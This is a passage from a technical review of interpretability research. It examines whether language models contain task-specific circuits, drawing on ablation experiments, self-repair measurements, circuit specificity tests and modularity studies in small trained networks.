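| Layer 1, head 31 | −81.2 | −40.9 | −8.0 | −25.8 |

Without head 29 of layer 1, the model often repeated a single sentence when solving a maths problem. On one coding test, it answered every question with the same function, which checked for prime numbers.

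Bair and colleagues left the universal heads out of their lists of task-specific heads, so the small losses on general benchmarks show only the effect of switching off the heads that remained. Maths depends on the universal heads at least as much as on the task-specific ones, so a complete circuit for maths would have to include both, and would share its universal heads with the circuits for many other tasks. Arora and colleagues similarly left out 12 neurons that appeared in all their circuits. Leaving out shared parts makes it easier to see what is special about a task, but makes the task look more self-contained than it is.

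### Choosing units by their activity

An older approach copies brain imaging more directly. To find the language areas in a person's brain, neuroscientists compare brain activity when the person reads sentences and when they read lists of invented words. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, applied the same comparison to language models, using 240 sentences and 240 lists of invented words. They called the units whose activity differed most "language-selective".

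In ten models of up to 13 billion parameters, ablating the 1% of units most selective for language badly damaged performance on tests of grammar and language understanding, and ablating even the top 0.125% had a clear effect. Ablating the same number of random units had little effect. For example, Mistral 7B continues "The quick brown fox" with "jumps over the lazy dog", both normally and after random units are ablated. After the language-selective units were ablated, it produced "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool".

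AlKhamissi and colleagues wrote that a model without its language units cannot understand its input and so fails at any task posed in words. Han and colleagues found that switching off language neurons hardly affected other domains. These results seem to conflict because the two groups selected different parts of the model. AlKhamissi and colleagues compared sentences with non-words, which picks out anything involved in reading language. Han and colleagues compared phrases such as "the key" and "the keys", which cancels most of what reading the two phrases has in common and leaves neurons that help choose a grammatical form. A model can presumably add numbers without the neurons that help choose between "is" and "are", but not without reading the question. Whether language looks separate from reasoning therefore depends on whether "language" means reading text or choosing grammatical forms.

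To find units for demanding reasoning, AlKhamissi and colleagues compared hard arithmetic with easy arithmetic. For social reasoning, they compared ten stories about people with false beliefs with ten about outdated photographs, maps or signs. Switching off the selected units had the expected effect in only three of ten models for demanding reasoning and four of ten for social reasoning.

A follow-up, *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025), found even less specialisation in 11 language models and 5 models that also process images, with up to 90 billion parameters. Ablating the most selective 1% of units did no more damage overall than ablating random ones. On a set of maths problems, ablating the units with the lowest activation did the most damage. Ablating units selected for arithmetic also harmed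 social reasoning more than ablating units selected for social reasoning.

These failures may reflect the selection method more than the models. A unit can be more active during hard problems without contributing to the answer, whereas attribution patching directly estimates a neuron's effect on the answer. Both studies also took their units from the outputs of whole transformer blocks. These units are single coordinates of the residual stream, which the architecture doesn't single out as it does MLP neurons.

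In the earlier paper *Modularity in Transformers*, Pochinkov, Jones and Rahman (2024) selected MLP neurons in Mistral 7B by their activity on different kinds of text, with partial success. Removing the neurons most active on biomedical papers lowered accuracy on medical exam questions. But removing those selected for philosophy papers harmed predictions on European Parliament proceedings more than removing those selected for the proceedings. Pochinkov and colleagues also repeated the selection in randomly initialised models, and found that the overlaps between types of text partly resembled those in the trained ones. Some of the overlap must therefore come from the data and the architecture rather than from training.

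### When later layers compensate

If a model loses a part and its output barely changes, the task may not need that part, or another part may have taken over. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) observed the second case in a 7-billion-parameter model recalling facts. When they ablated attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed more to the answer than before. This happened even though the model was trained without dropout, a method that teaches networks to cope with missing neurons.

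Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured such compensation for single heads. A head's direct effect is the amount its own output adds to the score of the correct next token. Suppose this is 0.5. If nothing compensated and no later part used the head's output, removing it would lower the score by 0.5. If the score falls by only 0.2, later parts of the model have made up the other 0.3:

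self-repair = change in score − change in direct effect = −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3

Researchers found self-repair in several families of models on ordinary text, but it was usually incomplete and very uneven. A model might compensate almost fully for the loss of an attention head on one token and not at all for the loss of the same head on the next. Sometimes the score rose when they removed a helpful head.

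A model can compensate for a missing part without having a spare copy of it. In the task where GPT-2 completes a sentence with the right name, three heads copy the name to the output, and two later heads normally suppress such copying. When researchers ablate the three copying heads, the later two have less to suppress, so they suppress less. *Copy Suppression* (2023) reports that these two heads account for 39% of the self-repair. McGrath and colleagues found that late MLP blocks also worked against the model's preferred answer less strongly after an ablation.

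Even simple rescaling can compensate. Before computing its final scores, a transformer divides the residual stream by a measure of its overall size. Removing a head often shrinks the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything else counts for more. If S is the size before the ablation and S′ the size after it, then, leaving aside any response from later heads and MLP blocks:

change in score = (S/S′ − 1) × original score + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

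With an original score of 15, a direct effect of 0.5 and a stream that shrinks by about 2%, this gives:

0.02 × 15 + 1.02 × (−0.5) = 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21

More than half of the expected loss has disappeared, although no other part of the model changed its behavior. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling might account for about 30% of self-repair.

A small loss is therefore weak evidence that a task does not use a part. Claims of modularity rely on small losses as well as large ones. The 2.5-point loss across domains and the 1.0-point loss on general benchmarks could both understate how much tasks share parts, if later layers compensated for the parts that were switched off.

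### Damage from unfamiliar states

Ablation can also exaggerate a part's importance by pushing the model into unfamiliar states, especially when it sets activations to zero. Rushing and Nanda compared three ways of ablating one head in a small Pythia model, on the tokens where the head helped most. Setting the head's output to zero shrank the residual stream on all of these tokens. Replacing it with the head's average output shrank the stream on 98.75% of them, and replacing it with the head's output from unrelated text did so on 90.66%.

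For the maths heads in Llama-3.1-8B, the choice of ablation method made little difference. Bair and colleagues measured a loss of 36.3 points on GSM8K with mean ablation and 40.6 with zero ablation. The result for the universal heads is less certain. Head 31 of layer 0 attends almost entirely to the marker at the start of the text. A first-layer head that always attended to the same marker would add nearly the same vector to the residual stream whatever the text. Zero ablation would remove this constant, which later layers had adapted to during training, while mean ablation would leave it in place. Some of the 47 points that Llama lost on code may therefore come from the missing constant and not from the loss of information about the program.

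### The Donkey Kong transistor

Even a clean ablation with a large, specific effect shows only that a task depends on a part, not what the part computes. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) illustrated this with a chip that engineers understand completely. The MOS 6502 was the processor in the Apple I, and a nearly identical version ran early Atari video games. Jonas and Kording simulated its 3,510 transistors, removed them one at a time, and checked whether the chip could still start each of three games: Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

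Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing any one of the other 385 affected some games but not others, and in some cases stopped only one. The chip has no part dedicated to Donkey Kong, although the usual logic of ablation would assign that role to any transistor that only Donkey Kong needs. Each transistor helps carry out simple operations, such as adding two bits, so removing it can stop a single game if only that game depends on the operation. The processor is modular, with separate circuits for arithmetic, for storing numbers and for decoding instructions. Removing transistors and watching which games fail does not reveal those modules, because the games do not correspond to them.

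Jonas and Kording expected that a transistor's apparent link to one game would not carry over to other games. The results from Han and colleagues are less open to this objection, because they selected neurons on one task and measured the damage on another. But tasks in the same domain may share operations, such as carrying a digit, and the neurons could serve those operations without being specialised for formal reasoning.

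Jonas and Kording suggested that lesions would reveal more if the chip repeated a single mathematical operation instead of running a whole game. The equivalent for a language model is a much narrower task than GSM8K. The ablations showed that Llama's maths performance depends heavily on two heads, but finding that these heads pick out the two numbers in a sum took a separate study of simple arithmetic and the heads' attention patterns.

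## Whether a circuit belongs to its task

Researchers usually judge a circuit by two ablation tests. They remove the circuit to see whether the behaviour fails, and they remove everything else to see whether the behaviour survives. But a set of parts can pass the first test for a task such as addition without being specific to that task. If the model needs those parts to produce any answer at all, removing them breaks every other task too.

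### Six published circuits

In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) defined three statistical tests for a perfect circuit. First, the circuit should do the task as well as the full model, so that neither beats the other clearly more often across prompts. Second, the model's score without the circuit should be independent of the full model's score. Third, every connection in the circuit should matter. As a benchmark for this third test, they added a random path to the circuit and measured the change when they removed one of that path's connections.

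The six circuits tested came from earlier research. Two were from transformers whose weights a compiler had written from a known program, and these behaved much as perfect circuits should. The other four came from trained models. Two of these were from very small transformers. The induction circuit, which copies from earlier in the text, passed the second and third tests, and a circuit that fills in variable names in the documentation of Python code passed only the third. The two circuits from GPT-2 passed none of the tests. One handles the name-completion task, and the other completes "The war lasted from the year 1842 to the year 18" with a later year.

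The GPT-2 circuits were still far from arbitrary, since both reproduced the model's behaviour better than random circuits containing 90% of the model. This test is easier to pass than it sounds, because a random circuit that leaves out a tenth of the model will often miss something essential. Shi and colleagues also found that they could remove about half of the connections in the date circuit, and about a fifth in the name circuit, with little effect on how well the circuits matched the model.

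When the researchers replaced activations with those from a corrupted prompt, removing either GPT-2 circuit did more damage than removing the whole model. This did not happen when they set the activations to zero instead. How necessary a circuit looks therefore depends partly on how it is removed.

### Measuring recurrence and specificity

Each of these tests covers one circuit on one task. Li and Subramani also compared circuits across examples and tasks. They call a circuit consistent if the same parts recur from one example to the next, and specific if removing it harms its own task more than removing another task's circuit does. Their six tasks were two-digit addition, Boolean logic, name completion, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and the easy and hard sets of ARC, a test of school science questions. They extracted circuits from 1,000 examples of each task and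 measured accuracy on 200 others. The five models were versions of Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3.

For their main results, they kept the highest-scoring 10% of parts for each example and defined the task's circuit as the parts that appeared in at least half of those lists. They measured consistency as reuse:

reuse = average over examples of (parts in both the example's list and the task's circuit / parts in the example's list)

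Suppose three examples give the lists {1, 2, 3, 4}, {1, 2, 3, 5} and {1, 2, 6, 7}. Parts 1, 2 and 3 each appear in at least half of the lists, so they form the circuit. They make up 3/4, 3/4 and 2/4 of the lists, so reuse, the average of these fractions, is 67%. If the rankings were random, almost certainly no part would appear in at least half of 1,000 lists, and reuse would be zero.

For specificity, they compared the damage done by different circuits to the same task:

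specificity gap = accuracy lost when the task's own circuit is removed − average accuracy lost when another task's circuit is removed

If removing the addition circuit lowers the addition score by 60 points, and removing one of the other five circuits lowers it by 30 points on average, the gap is 30 points.

Li and Subramani scored the parts with EAP-IG, a form of attribution patching that uses integrated gradients, and with RelP, which Arora and colleagues also used. The table also shows how much more accuracy the models lost when the researchers removed the circuit than when they removed a random set of parts, as a share of the original accuracy.

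| Parts and method | Median reuse | Extra loss compared with a random set | Gap with zero ablation (points) | Gap with mean ablation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 56% | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Components, RelP | 78.4% | 11% | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 49% | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 50% | 26.8 | 30.7 |

Circuits made of whole components recur across examples but hardly belong to their tasks. Circuits made of neurons belong to their tasks, but most neurons that matter for one example do not matter for another. This contrast appeared with both scoring methods and both kinds of ablation, so the unfamiliar states that zero ablation creates probably do not explain it.

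The component circuits from RelP are a weaker test of specificity because removing them did only slightly more damage than removing random components. Their average gap of 5.4 points also comes almost entirely from the two Gemma models, where it was 13 to 14 points. In the other three models, it was between −1.0 and 1.1 points.

### The weight of the MLP blocks

For the Gemma models, simple counting explains much of the overlap under EAP-IG. Gemma 2 2B has 208 attention heads and 26 MLP blocks, so the top 10% is 24 components. On a typical addition prompt, nearly all 24 are MLP blocks. Any two lists that each contain 24 of the 26 blocks must share at least 22:

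smallest possible overlap = 24 + 24 − 26 = 22  
smallest possible Jaccard index = 22 / 26 ≈ 0.85

This minimum does not depend on the tasks. Some of the real circuits contain only a few heads, which lowers the overlap, but every pair of tasks in the Gemma models had a Jaccard index of at least 0.62. Boolean logic and name completion had identical circuits.

A model that has lost nearly all its MLP blocks can probably do very little. Removing any of the circuits then looks equally damaging, which hides any specificity gap. Li and Subramani drew their random comparison sets from outside the circuit and tried to match its mix of heads and MLP blocks, but in Gemma only a few MLP blocks are left to draw from.

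In the larger component sets of the other models, MLP blocks account for only part of the overlap. When the researchers kept the top 30% of components in Llama-3.2-3B, the addition circuit had 207 components and shared 139 of them, on average, with another task's circuit. The model has only 28 MLP blocks, so at least 111 of the shared components were attention heads. Choosing heads at random would give about 48 shared heads.

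The addition circuit was still specific in most models when it included only the top 1% of components. Li and Subramani also removed only the components in one task's circuit but not another's, this time counting only components that appeared in every example's list. For addition, this removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. For each of the other five tasks, it reduced accuracy elsewhere about as much as on the task itself, or more.

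### Why neuron circuits vary between examples

Neuron reuse is low partly because the lists are long. The top 10% contains about 23,000 to 35,000 neurons, while Arora and colleagues needed only about 200 for verb agreement. Most neurons on such a long list probably have small effects, and their ranking could easily change from one prompt to the next.

Shorter lists of neurons allow more reuse on some tasks. Reuse cannot exceed the size of the circuit divided by the length of each list, so the published circuit sizes give an upper limit. In Gemma 2 2B, going from the top 10% of neurons to the top 1% raises this limit from 3.6% to 14.5% for addition, but it stays below 2% for the hard ARC questions. Those questions cover many scientific subjects, so each may actually depend on different neurons.

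Li and Subramani found more direct evidence of this when they repeated the analysis on Gemma 2 2B with sparse autoencoder latents. The latents mostly behaved like neurons. Average reuse was 17.3% for latents, 9.4% for neurons in the same model and more than 90% for components. Most of the difference between latents and neurons came from addition. The specificity gap was 28.3% of the original accuracy for latents, 29.7% for neurons and −0.2% for components. The main advantage of latents was that their circuits were smaller, with an average of 226 units compared with 2,242 for neuron circuits.

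In the name-completion task, 256 latents appeared in the lists for at least half of the examples. Removing all of them left the model's accuracy at 100%. But when the researchers removed each example's top 10% of latents, the log-probability of the correct name fell by 12 to 20, making that name at least 160,000 times less likely. They concluded that the recurring latents represent the sentence template and that the latents that select the name differ from example to example.

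The second ablation also removed many more latents, between 1,000 and 3,000 per example, so the two results do not show how much each latent matters. The explanation is still plausible, because a model that has separate features for "Mary" and "John" will need different features to output each name. No fixed list of latents could then describe how the model completes names in general. Li and Subramani suggest that researchers might instead define a circuit as a "fuzzy" subgraph that varies with the input.

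### More than one circuit for a task

The two scoring methods, EAP-IG and RelP, often disagreed about which parts matter. Their component circuits for the same task had an average Jaccard index of only 0.23, and their neuron circuits 0.16. EAP-IG's component circuits for two different tasks averaged 0.56, so the choice of method changed the circuit more than the choice of task did. MLP blocks inflate the 0.56 figure, but RelP's component circuits for two different tasks also overlapped more, at about 0.38, than the two methods' component circuits for the same task.

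At least one method may be making errors, as attribution patching often does. Or the task may have several valid circuits. For example, if either of two heads is enough to copy the correct name to the output, a circuit with only one of them reproduces the behaviour, so two valid circuits can have different copying heads.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) studied networks that computed simple logical functions and were small enough that every candidate explanation could be checked. They found that several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and that a single circuit could have several interpretations. Nobody can check every candidate in a full-sized language model, so a circuit found there may be one of several that reproduce the behaviour. The circuits found for two tasks may therefore differ partly because of which ones the search happened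 to pick.

### Language and arithmetic

Two other comparisons of circuits found much more separation between tasks. In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) studied ten tasks in five models with two to eight billion parameters. Five tasks concern the form of language, such as verb agreement and the plurals of invented words. The other five require the model to use language to do something, such as recall a capital city or track which object is in which box.

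Their circuits consist of edges, the connections between components. They made each circuit just large enough to recover 85% of the model's performance, which took between 0.71% and 3% of the edges on average. The median Jaccard index between two tasks' circuits was 0.11. Circuits for tasks about form overlapped with each other only slightly more (0.15) than with those of the other group (0.11), so the results showed no sign of a single language region.

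Hanna and colleagues then tested whether one task's circuit could do another task. They ran the model on the second task and kept only the edges in that circuit intact, replacing everything else with activations from a corrupted prompt. They call the resulting score cross-task faithfulness. A score of 1 means the first task's circuit does the second task as well as the full model, and 0 means it does no better than the full model does on the corrupted prompt.

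The median score was 0.11 between two tasks about form and 0.14 between two tasks about use. Between the groups, it was 0.01 in one direction and 0.05 in the other. A clustering based on these scores put all the tasks about form together, apart from the rest. The groups are therefore distinct, but even within a group, a typical circuit recovers only about a tenth of the performance on another task.

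*Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano, 2026) uses the same edge-based method with more closely matched tasks. In one task, the model calculates an expression such as "2 * 1 + 3". In another, it does the same calculation written in words, and in a third, it spells out the expression without calculating it. The language tasks include verb agreement and naming a thing's category. The table shows cross-task faithfulness for some of the tasks in Qwen3-8B, using the top 2.5% of edges.

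| Circuit taken from | Sums in digits | Sums in words | Spelling out | Verb agreement | Categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums in digits | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.40 | −0.01 | 0.07 |
| Sums in words | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.57 | −0.01 | 0.07 |
| Spelling out | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Verb agreement | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.06 | 1.13 | 0.25 |
| Categories | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.94 |

The circuit for sums written in words does sums in digits as well as the circuit for digits does, so these circuits don't depend much on how the sum is written. They recover almost none of the performance on the two language tasks, which is good evidence that they lack something those tasks need.

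The separation is weaker in the other direction. The two language circuits recover 0.24 and 0.29 of the performance on sums in digits, which is 40% to 48% of what the arithmetic circuit recovers. Without scores for random sets of edges, it is hard to know how much of this any set of the same size would recover. A language circuit can also do poorly on another language task. The circuit for categories recovers only 0.07 of the performance on verb agreement, about as little as the arithmetic circuits recover on categories.

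Kisako and colleagues also compared the parsing of sentences with the parsing of arithmetic expressions, because linguists have long pointed out that both have nested structures. Neither parsing circuit could do the other's task well. They concluded that circuits for language and arithmetic are largely separate. But they warned that a few shared edges could be very important, so a small overlap would not mean that the mechanisms are independent.

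### How these results fit together

Part of the conflict comes from using different tests. Suppose task A needs parts s and a, while task B needs parts s and b. If we remove A's circuit, B fails too because it has lost s, so A's circuit is not specific by the test of Li and Subramani. If we keep only A's circuit, B still fails because b is missing, so the two tasks have separate circuits by the test of Hanna and Kisako and their colleagues. Both results describe the same model, in which the two circuits have a Jaccard index of 1/3.

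The MLP blocks are good candidates for s. Hanna and colleagues found every MLP block in every circuit they studied, and they describe these blocks as a backbone running through the whole model. Counting edges makes the backbone less visible, because two circuits can pass through the same block along different edges. If two circuits share all their components but none of their edges, their Jaccard index is 1 for components and 0 for edges. Removing a component also removes all its edges, including those that only other tasks use.

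The choice between components and edges does not fully explain why studies find different amounts of overlap. Hanna and colleagues repeated their analysis with components and still found little overlap between most tasks, even though the circuits now contained about a quarter of the model. Li and Subramani found much more overlap when they kept the top 30%. The two studies used different tasks and scored the parts differently. Li and Subramani measured the log-probability of the correct answer, while Hanna and colleagues measured how strongly the model preferred correct answers to incorrect ones. The second measure cancels the effect of any part that raises both equally, so it may leave out more of the general-purpose parts. Neither study tests which of these differences matters most.

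Hanna and colleagues also report results for "neurons", but their units are the individual coordinates of each component's output. Arora and colleagues found much larger circuits with these units than with MLP neurons. This probably explains why Hanna and colleagues' neuron circuits were so large, and why those circuits cannot settle the question for MLP neurons.

The ablation experiments fit more easily. Han and colleagues found that removing the top neurons for one kind of task did little damage to other kinds, which agrees with the large specificity gap for neurons. They did not test whether the same neurons recur from one example to the next. Bair and colleagues found five heads that Llama needed for maths but hardly used elsewhere. They removed no MLP blocks, and they left out the universal heads that many tasks need. In a Llama model of 700 components, the top 10% is 70, including most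 or all of the MLP blocks. A model can easily have five maths-specific heads even if most of its top 70 components are not specific to maths.

Some of the differences could still come from how the studies removed parts of the network. Li and Subramani got much the same results with mean ablation as with zero ablation. But mean ablation keeps only the average activity of a part, while patching in activity from a similar prompt, as Hanna and Kisako and their colleagues did, also keeps whatever the two prompts have in common.

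Hanna and colleagues raise a different objection to the experiments of AlKhamissi and colleagues, who selected language units by their activity and set them to zero. Some units in a language model have activations up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer. A search for large differences in activity tends to find these units, and setting them to zero can ruin the model even if they are not specific to language.

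### Training only the circuit

If a circuit contains the mechanism for a task, training only that circuit might improve performance on the task without disturbing others. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in Mistral 7B in *Navigating by Old Maps*. They selected 800 components (single weight matrices) that mattered for arithmetic, froze all the others, and trained the model on arithmetic while trying to preserve its performance on science questions.

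This gave better accuracy than training the whole model. But training 800 randomly chosen components worked about as well, so the benefit seems to come from training fewer weights rather than from choosing the right ones.

Chen and colleagues suggest that the circuit changes during training, which makes the original circuit a poor guide to the weights that will matter later. When they trained the whole model, the circuits did shift, especially in the attention weights, even on sets of examples that the model had answered perfectly beforehand. They also extracted a circuit after ordinary training, went back to the original model, and trained only the components in that later circuit. This worked better than training the original circuit, which had not helped, so the later circuit did contain useful information about the task.

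They then varied the number of components from 500 to 4,000. They report that the best circuits had 3,000 to 3,500 components, close to 80% of all the candidates. A circuit that large barely narrows down which components matter. But the evidence for this size is weak, because neither the number nor the choice of components made much difference to accuracy on arithmetic. Accuracy was between 0.71 and 0.76 at every size, and between 0.72 and 0.75 for random sets.

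### Shared parts as reusable machinery

Low specificity counts against modularity only if separate tasks should have separate circuits. Li and Subramani point out that training may instead produce general operations that many tasks use. Engineers design processors this way. The chip that Jonas and Kording studied was modular even though the games it ran shared a circuit for arithmetic.

Li and Subramani found some signs of such general operations in Llama-3.2-3B. All six of its task circuits shared 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. One head sent about three quarters of its attention to the marker at the start of the text, so it probably carried little information about any task. Another focused on the text of the prompt more than almost any other head did. It attended strongly to the digits in addition problems, to the words "true" and "false" in Boolean logic, and to the names in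 name completion. This head may fetch whatever information the current task requires.

Earlier studies also found that related tasks share parts. Li and Subramani cite a finding that, in GPT-2 Medium, 78% of the attention heads in the name-completion circuit also belonged to the circuit for a task about coloured objects. Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2025) found in *Circuit Compositions* that similar string-editing operations had overlapping circuits, which could be combined to represent more complex operations. Combining circuits in this way is better evidence of reusable parts than overlap alone, because two circuits can overlap just by containing parts that every task needs.

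The case for reuse is weaker for the MLP blocks. Each block in Gemma 2 2B has 9,216 neurons, so two tasks could each use 100 neurons in a block, with none in common, and a component-level analysis would still count the block as shared. The neuron circuits suggest that this happens often. Apart from the two sets of ARC questions, no pair of tasks had a Jaccard index above 0.19 in any model, though the overlap may be low partly because the neuron circuits themselves are inconsistent. To show that a block is reusable, researchers would need to find neurons in it that do the same job for different tasks. Li and Subramani left the analysis of the MLP blocks to future work.

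## Networks trained under controlled conditions

Studying language models is a poor way to find out why some tasks share parts of a network and others don't, because the data, architecture and training all affect the result at once. Researchers have therefore trained networks under conditions they control. Some chose a task with known subtasks and checked whether the network separated them. Others restricted the network's connections and checked whether the circuits became simpler.

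### Changing goals and costly connections

Biologists ask a similar question about brains, metabolism and gene regulation, whose networks are often modular. In 2005 Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon proposed that modules evolve when goals keep changing but share the same subproblems. In one test task, a network with a simulated eye of eight pixels has to report whether there is an object on both the left and the right or, at other times, on either side. When the goal changes, a network with separate left and right detectors only has to change how it combines their outputs. In simulations, networks became modular under changing goals of this kind but not under a constant goal. *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, 2009) reports the same effect in a model simple enough to solve with equations.

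Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, tested another explanation, which is that connections are expensive to build and maintain. They evolved networks on the eye task with a constant goal. In 50 runs they selected only for correct answers, and in another 50 they also favoured networks with less wiring. They measured structural modularity with a standard score:

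Q = share of connections inside modules − share expected in a random network

After 25,000 generations, the modularity score Q was 0.42 with the wiring cost and 0.18 without it. The left and right inputs fell into separate modules in 56% of the runs with the cost and in none of the runs without it. The networks evolved with the cost also gave more correct answers and adapted faster. When the goal changed from "both sides" to "either side", they typically needed 3 generations, compared with 65 for the networks evolved without it.

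Clune and colleagues also searched for the best-performing network at each combination of modularity and wiring cost, and found networks with perfect scores at both high and low modularity. Selecting only for correct answers therefore gives no reason to expect modules. But selecting for low wiring cost also raised modularity, though by less, on a task with no separate parts, so modular wiring does not prove that a network has divided its task into subtasks.

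Neither pressure has a close counterpart in ordinary language model training. The models learn from many tasks mixed together rather than one goal after another, and a nonzero weight takes no more computation than a zero on standard hardware. Penalties on the size of weights are the closest equivalent to a wiring cost, but Filan and colleagues found that they do not reliably produce clusters.

In 2023 Ziming Liu, Eric Gan and Max Tegmark introduced brain-inspired modular training, which adds a penalty for long connections to gradient-based training. They gave each neuron a position in space and swapped neurons to shorten the connections. Small networks trained this way formed visible modules for independent parts of a formula. Gabriel Béna and Dan Goodman point out in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* that earlier attempts to produce modules by penalizing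 wiring during learning needed an additional technique.

### When modular wiring produces separate functions

Béna and Goodman fixed the wiring of a network and measured what each module learned. The network had two densely connected modules of 25 neurons each, and each module received an image of one handwritten digit. The correct answer was one of the two digits, and which one depended on whether they had the same parity (both odd or both even). Each module could therefore identify its own digit and pass on only its parity, which is a single bit.

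If p is the share of possible connections between the modules that actually exist, the modularity score is:

Q = (1 − p) / (2 × (1 + p))

Q is 0 when every connection exists and 0.5 when none do. The modules specialised only weakly even when Q was above 0.4, and specialisation rose sharply only as Q approached 0.5. Counting the connections helps to explain this. There are 25 × 25 = 625 possible connections in each direction, so:

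69 connections: Q ≈ 0.40  
6 connections: Q ≈ 0.49  
1 connection: Q ≈ 0.498

Even in a network with a Q of 0.4, which looks highly modular, the 69 connections between its modules can carry far more than the one bit the task requires, so each module can receive information about both digits. Béna and Goodman measured specialisation by reading the digits from each module's activity, by removing a module, and by correlating activity with each digit. All three methods gave similar results, so the weak specialisation is unlikely to come from the choice of measure.

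Modules also specialised more when they had few neurons, when they received separate inputs, and when one digit gave little information about the other. If both modules received both digits, they specialised mainly when neither module was large enough to identify both digits by itself. During a single run of the network, modules with many connections between them were specialised at first but lost much of their specialisation as soon as they exchanged information.

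The components of a transformer all read the same residual stream, so they resemble modules with shared inputs, which should make specialisation harder. It is less clear whether capacity is scarce, because a large model has far more neurons than any one task needs, but superposition suggests it has too few for everything it learns. The two-module experiment therefore doesn't predict how specialised a language model will be, though it explains how Golechha and colleagues could use a clusterability penalty to separate groups of neurons almost completely without making them specialise.

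### Specialised parts that networks do not reuse

In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) tested whether a network uses different parts for different tasks and whether it reuses the same part when the same job recurs. A network might do the first without the second. The researchers trained a network on a whole task, froze its weights, and then trained a mask, a list of decisions to keep or delete each weight, on one subtask. The mask started with a 90% chance of keeping each weight, and a penalty lowered that chance unless the weight helped with the subtask. The surviving weights were the network's module for that subtask.

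One test of specialisation used networks trained to add or multiply two numbers, with an extra input that specified the operation. The two operations shared many weights near the inputs and outputs but fewer in the middle layers. Multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition.

To test reuse, the researchers gave networks four numbers and asked for a + b and c + d. One adder would have been enough for both sums, but the networks learned two. The table shows what happened when the researchers deleted all the weights in the mask for one sum. The LSTM processes its input over several steps, so it could have used the same adder for both sums in turn.

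| Network | Weights deleted | Accuracy on a + b | Accuracy on c + d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | Those for a + b | 20% | 94% |
| Feedforward | Those for c + d | 92% | 21% |
| LSTM | Those for a + b | 2% | 100% |
| LSTM | Those for c + d | 99% | 2% |

Csordás and colleagues suggest that reusing an adder is difficult because of routing. The network has to bring c and d to the place where it adds a and b, in the same format, and then send the result to a different output. Ordinary weights change information as they move it, so learning to move the numbers without altering their format is harder than learning a second adder.

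Transformers apply the same weights at every position in the text, so a sum at the start of a prompt and one at the end reuse the same heads and neurons. The double-addition result may therefore not hold for language models. But Csordás and colleagues also found a failure of reuse in a transformer trained to translate commands such as "jump twice" into actions. They trained it on all the commands, then trained a mask on a set that included "jump" alone but no combinations of "jump" with other words. With the mask applied, the transformer did badly on the missing combinations. If it had used one general rule for "twice", the mask should have kept that rule, because other commands in the set also needed it. Some weights must therefore have served particular combinations. A circuit found from one set of examples can miss such weights, even when the other examples follow the same rules.

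In image classifiers, Csordás and colleagues found weights that mattered for only one class. Deleting the weights used only for aeroplanes made the network misclassify aeroplanes as birds and ships, but did little harm to its performance on other classes. Hod and colleagues had found no such specialisation in groups of neurons. The two results are compatible because a network can use the same neuron for two classes through different weights.

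### How training can gather a feature into one head

Bair and colleagues found heads that Llama needs for maths but hardly uses elsewhere. Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026), in *Can Capability Enhancement Be Localized?*, looked for the reverse, heads whose removal improves a task. They removed each head in turn, took the ten whose removal helped most, and tried every combination of up to three of those. They then tested the best combination on new questions. Accuracy rose in all twelve combinations of model and task, with no further training:

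| Model | Arithmetic | Yes/no questions | Choosing a continuation | Writing code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 70.4% → 83.5% | 82.6% → 84.9% | 75.8% → 77.1% | 50.4% → 52.0% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 89.5% → 90.9% | 80.2% → 82.4% | 75.0% → 76.7% | 60.4% → 62.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68.0% → 74.3% | 78.7% → 81.3% | 71.6% → 73.8% | 47.8% → 53.0% |

The smallest gains on code are eight or nine problems out of 500, which could be luck, but SmolLM3's gain of 131 questions out of 1,000 on arithmetic is too large to be luck. A search only for the parts a task depends on would miss these heads, even though they affect the answers.

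Nguyen and colleagues then proved that training can create such heads in a very simple attention model. Suppose U, V and W are each +1 or −1 at random, and the model has to learn two tasks:

task A: given U and V, answer V  
task B: given U and W, answer 2U + W

The model's prediction is a weighted sum:

prediction = w₀U + w₁V + w₂W

The best values of w₁ and w₂ are both 1. But task A needs w₀ to be 0, task B needs it to be 2, and the model has to use one value for both. With the other two weights correct, the average squared errors are:

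task A: w₀²  
task B: (2 − w₀)²

The total is smallest when w₀ = 1, which leaves an error of 1 on each task.

The model has three heads, and each of the three weights w₀, w₁ and w₂ is the sum of the heads' contributions. The training loss depends only on these sums, so each head could contribute a third of w₀. Gradient descent from small random weights instead puts almost all of w₀ into one head, and does the same for w₁ and w₂.

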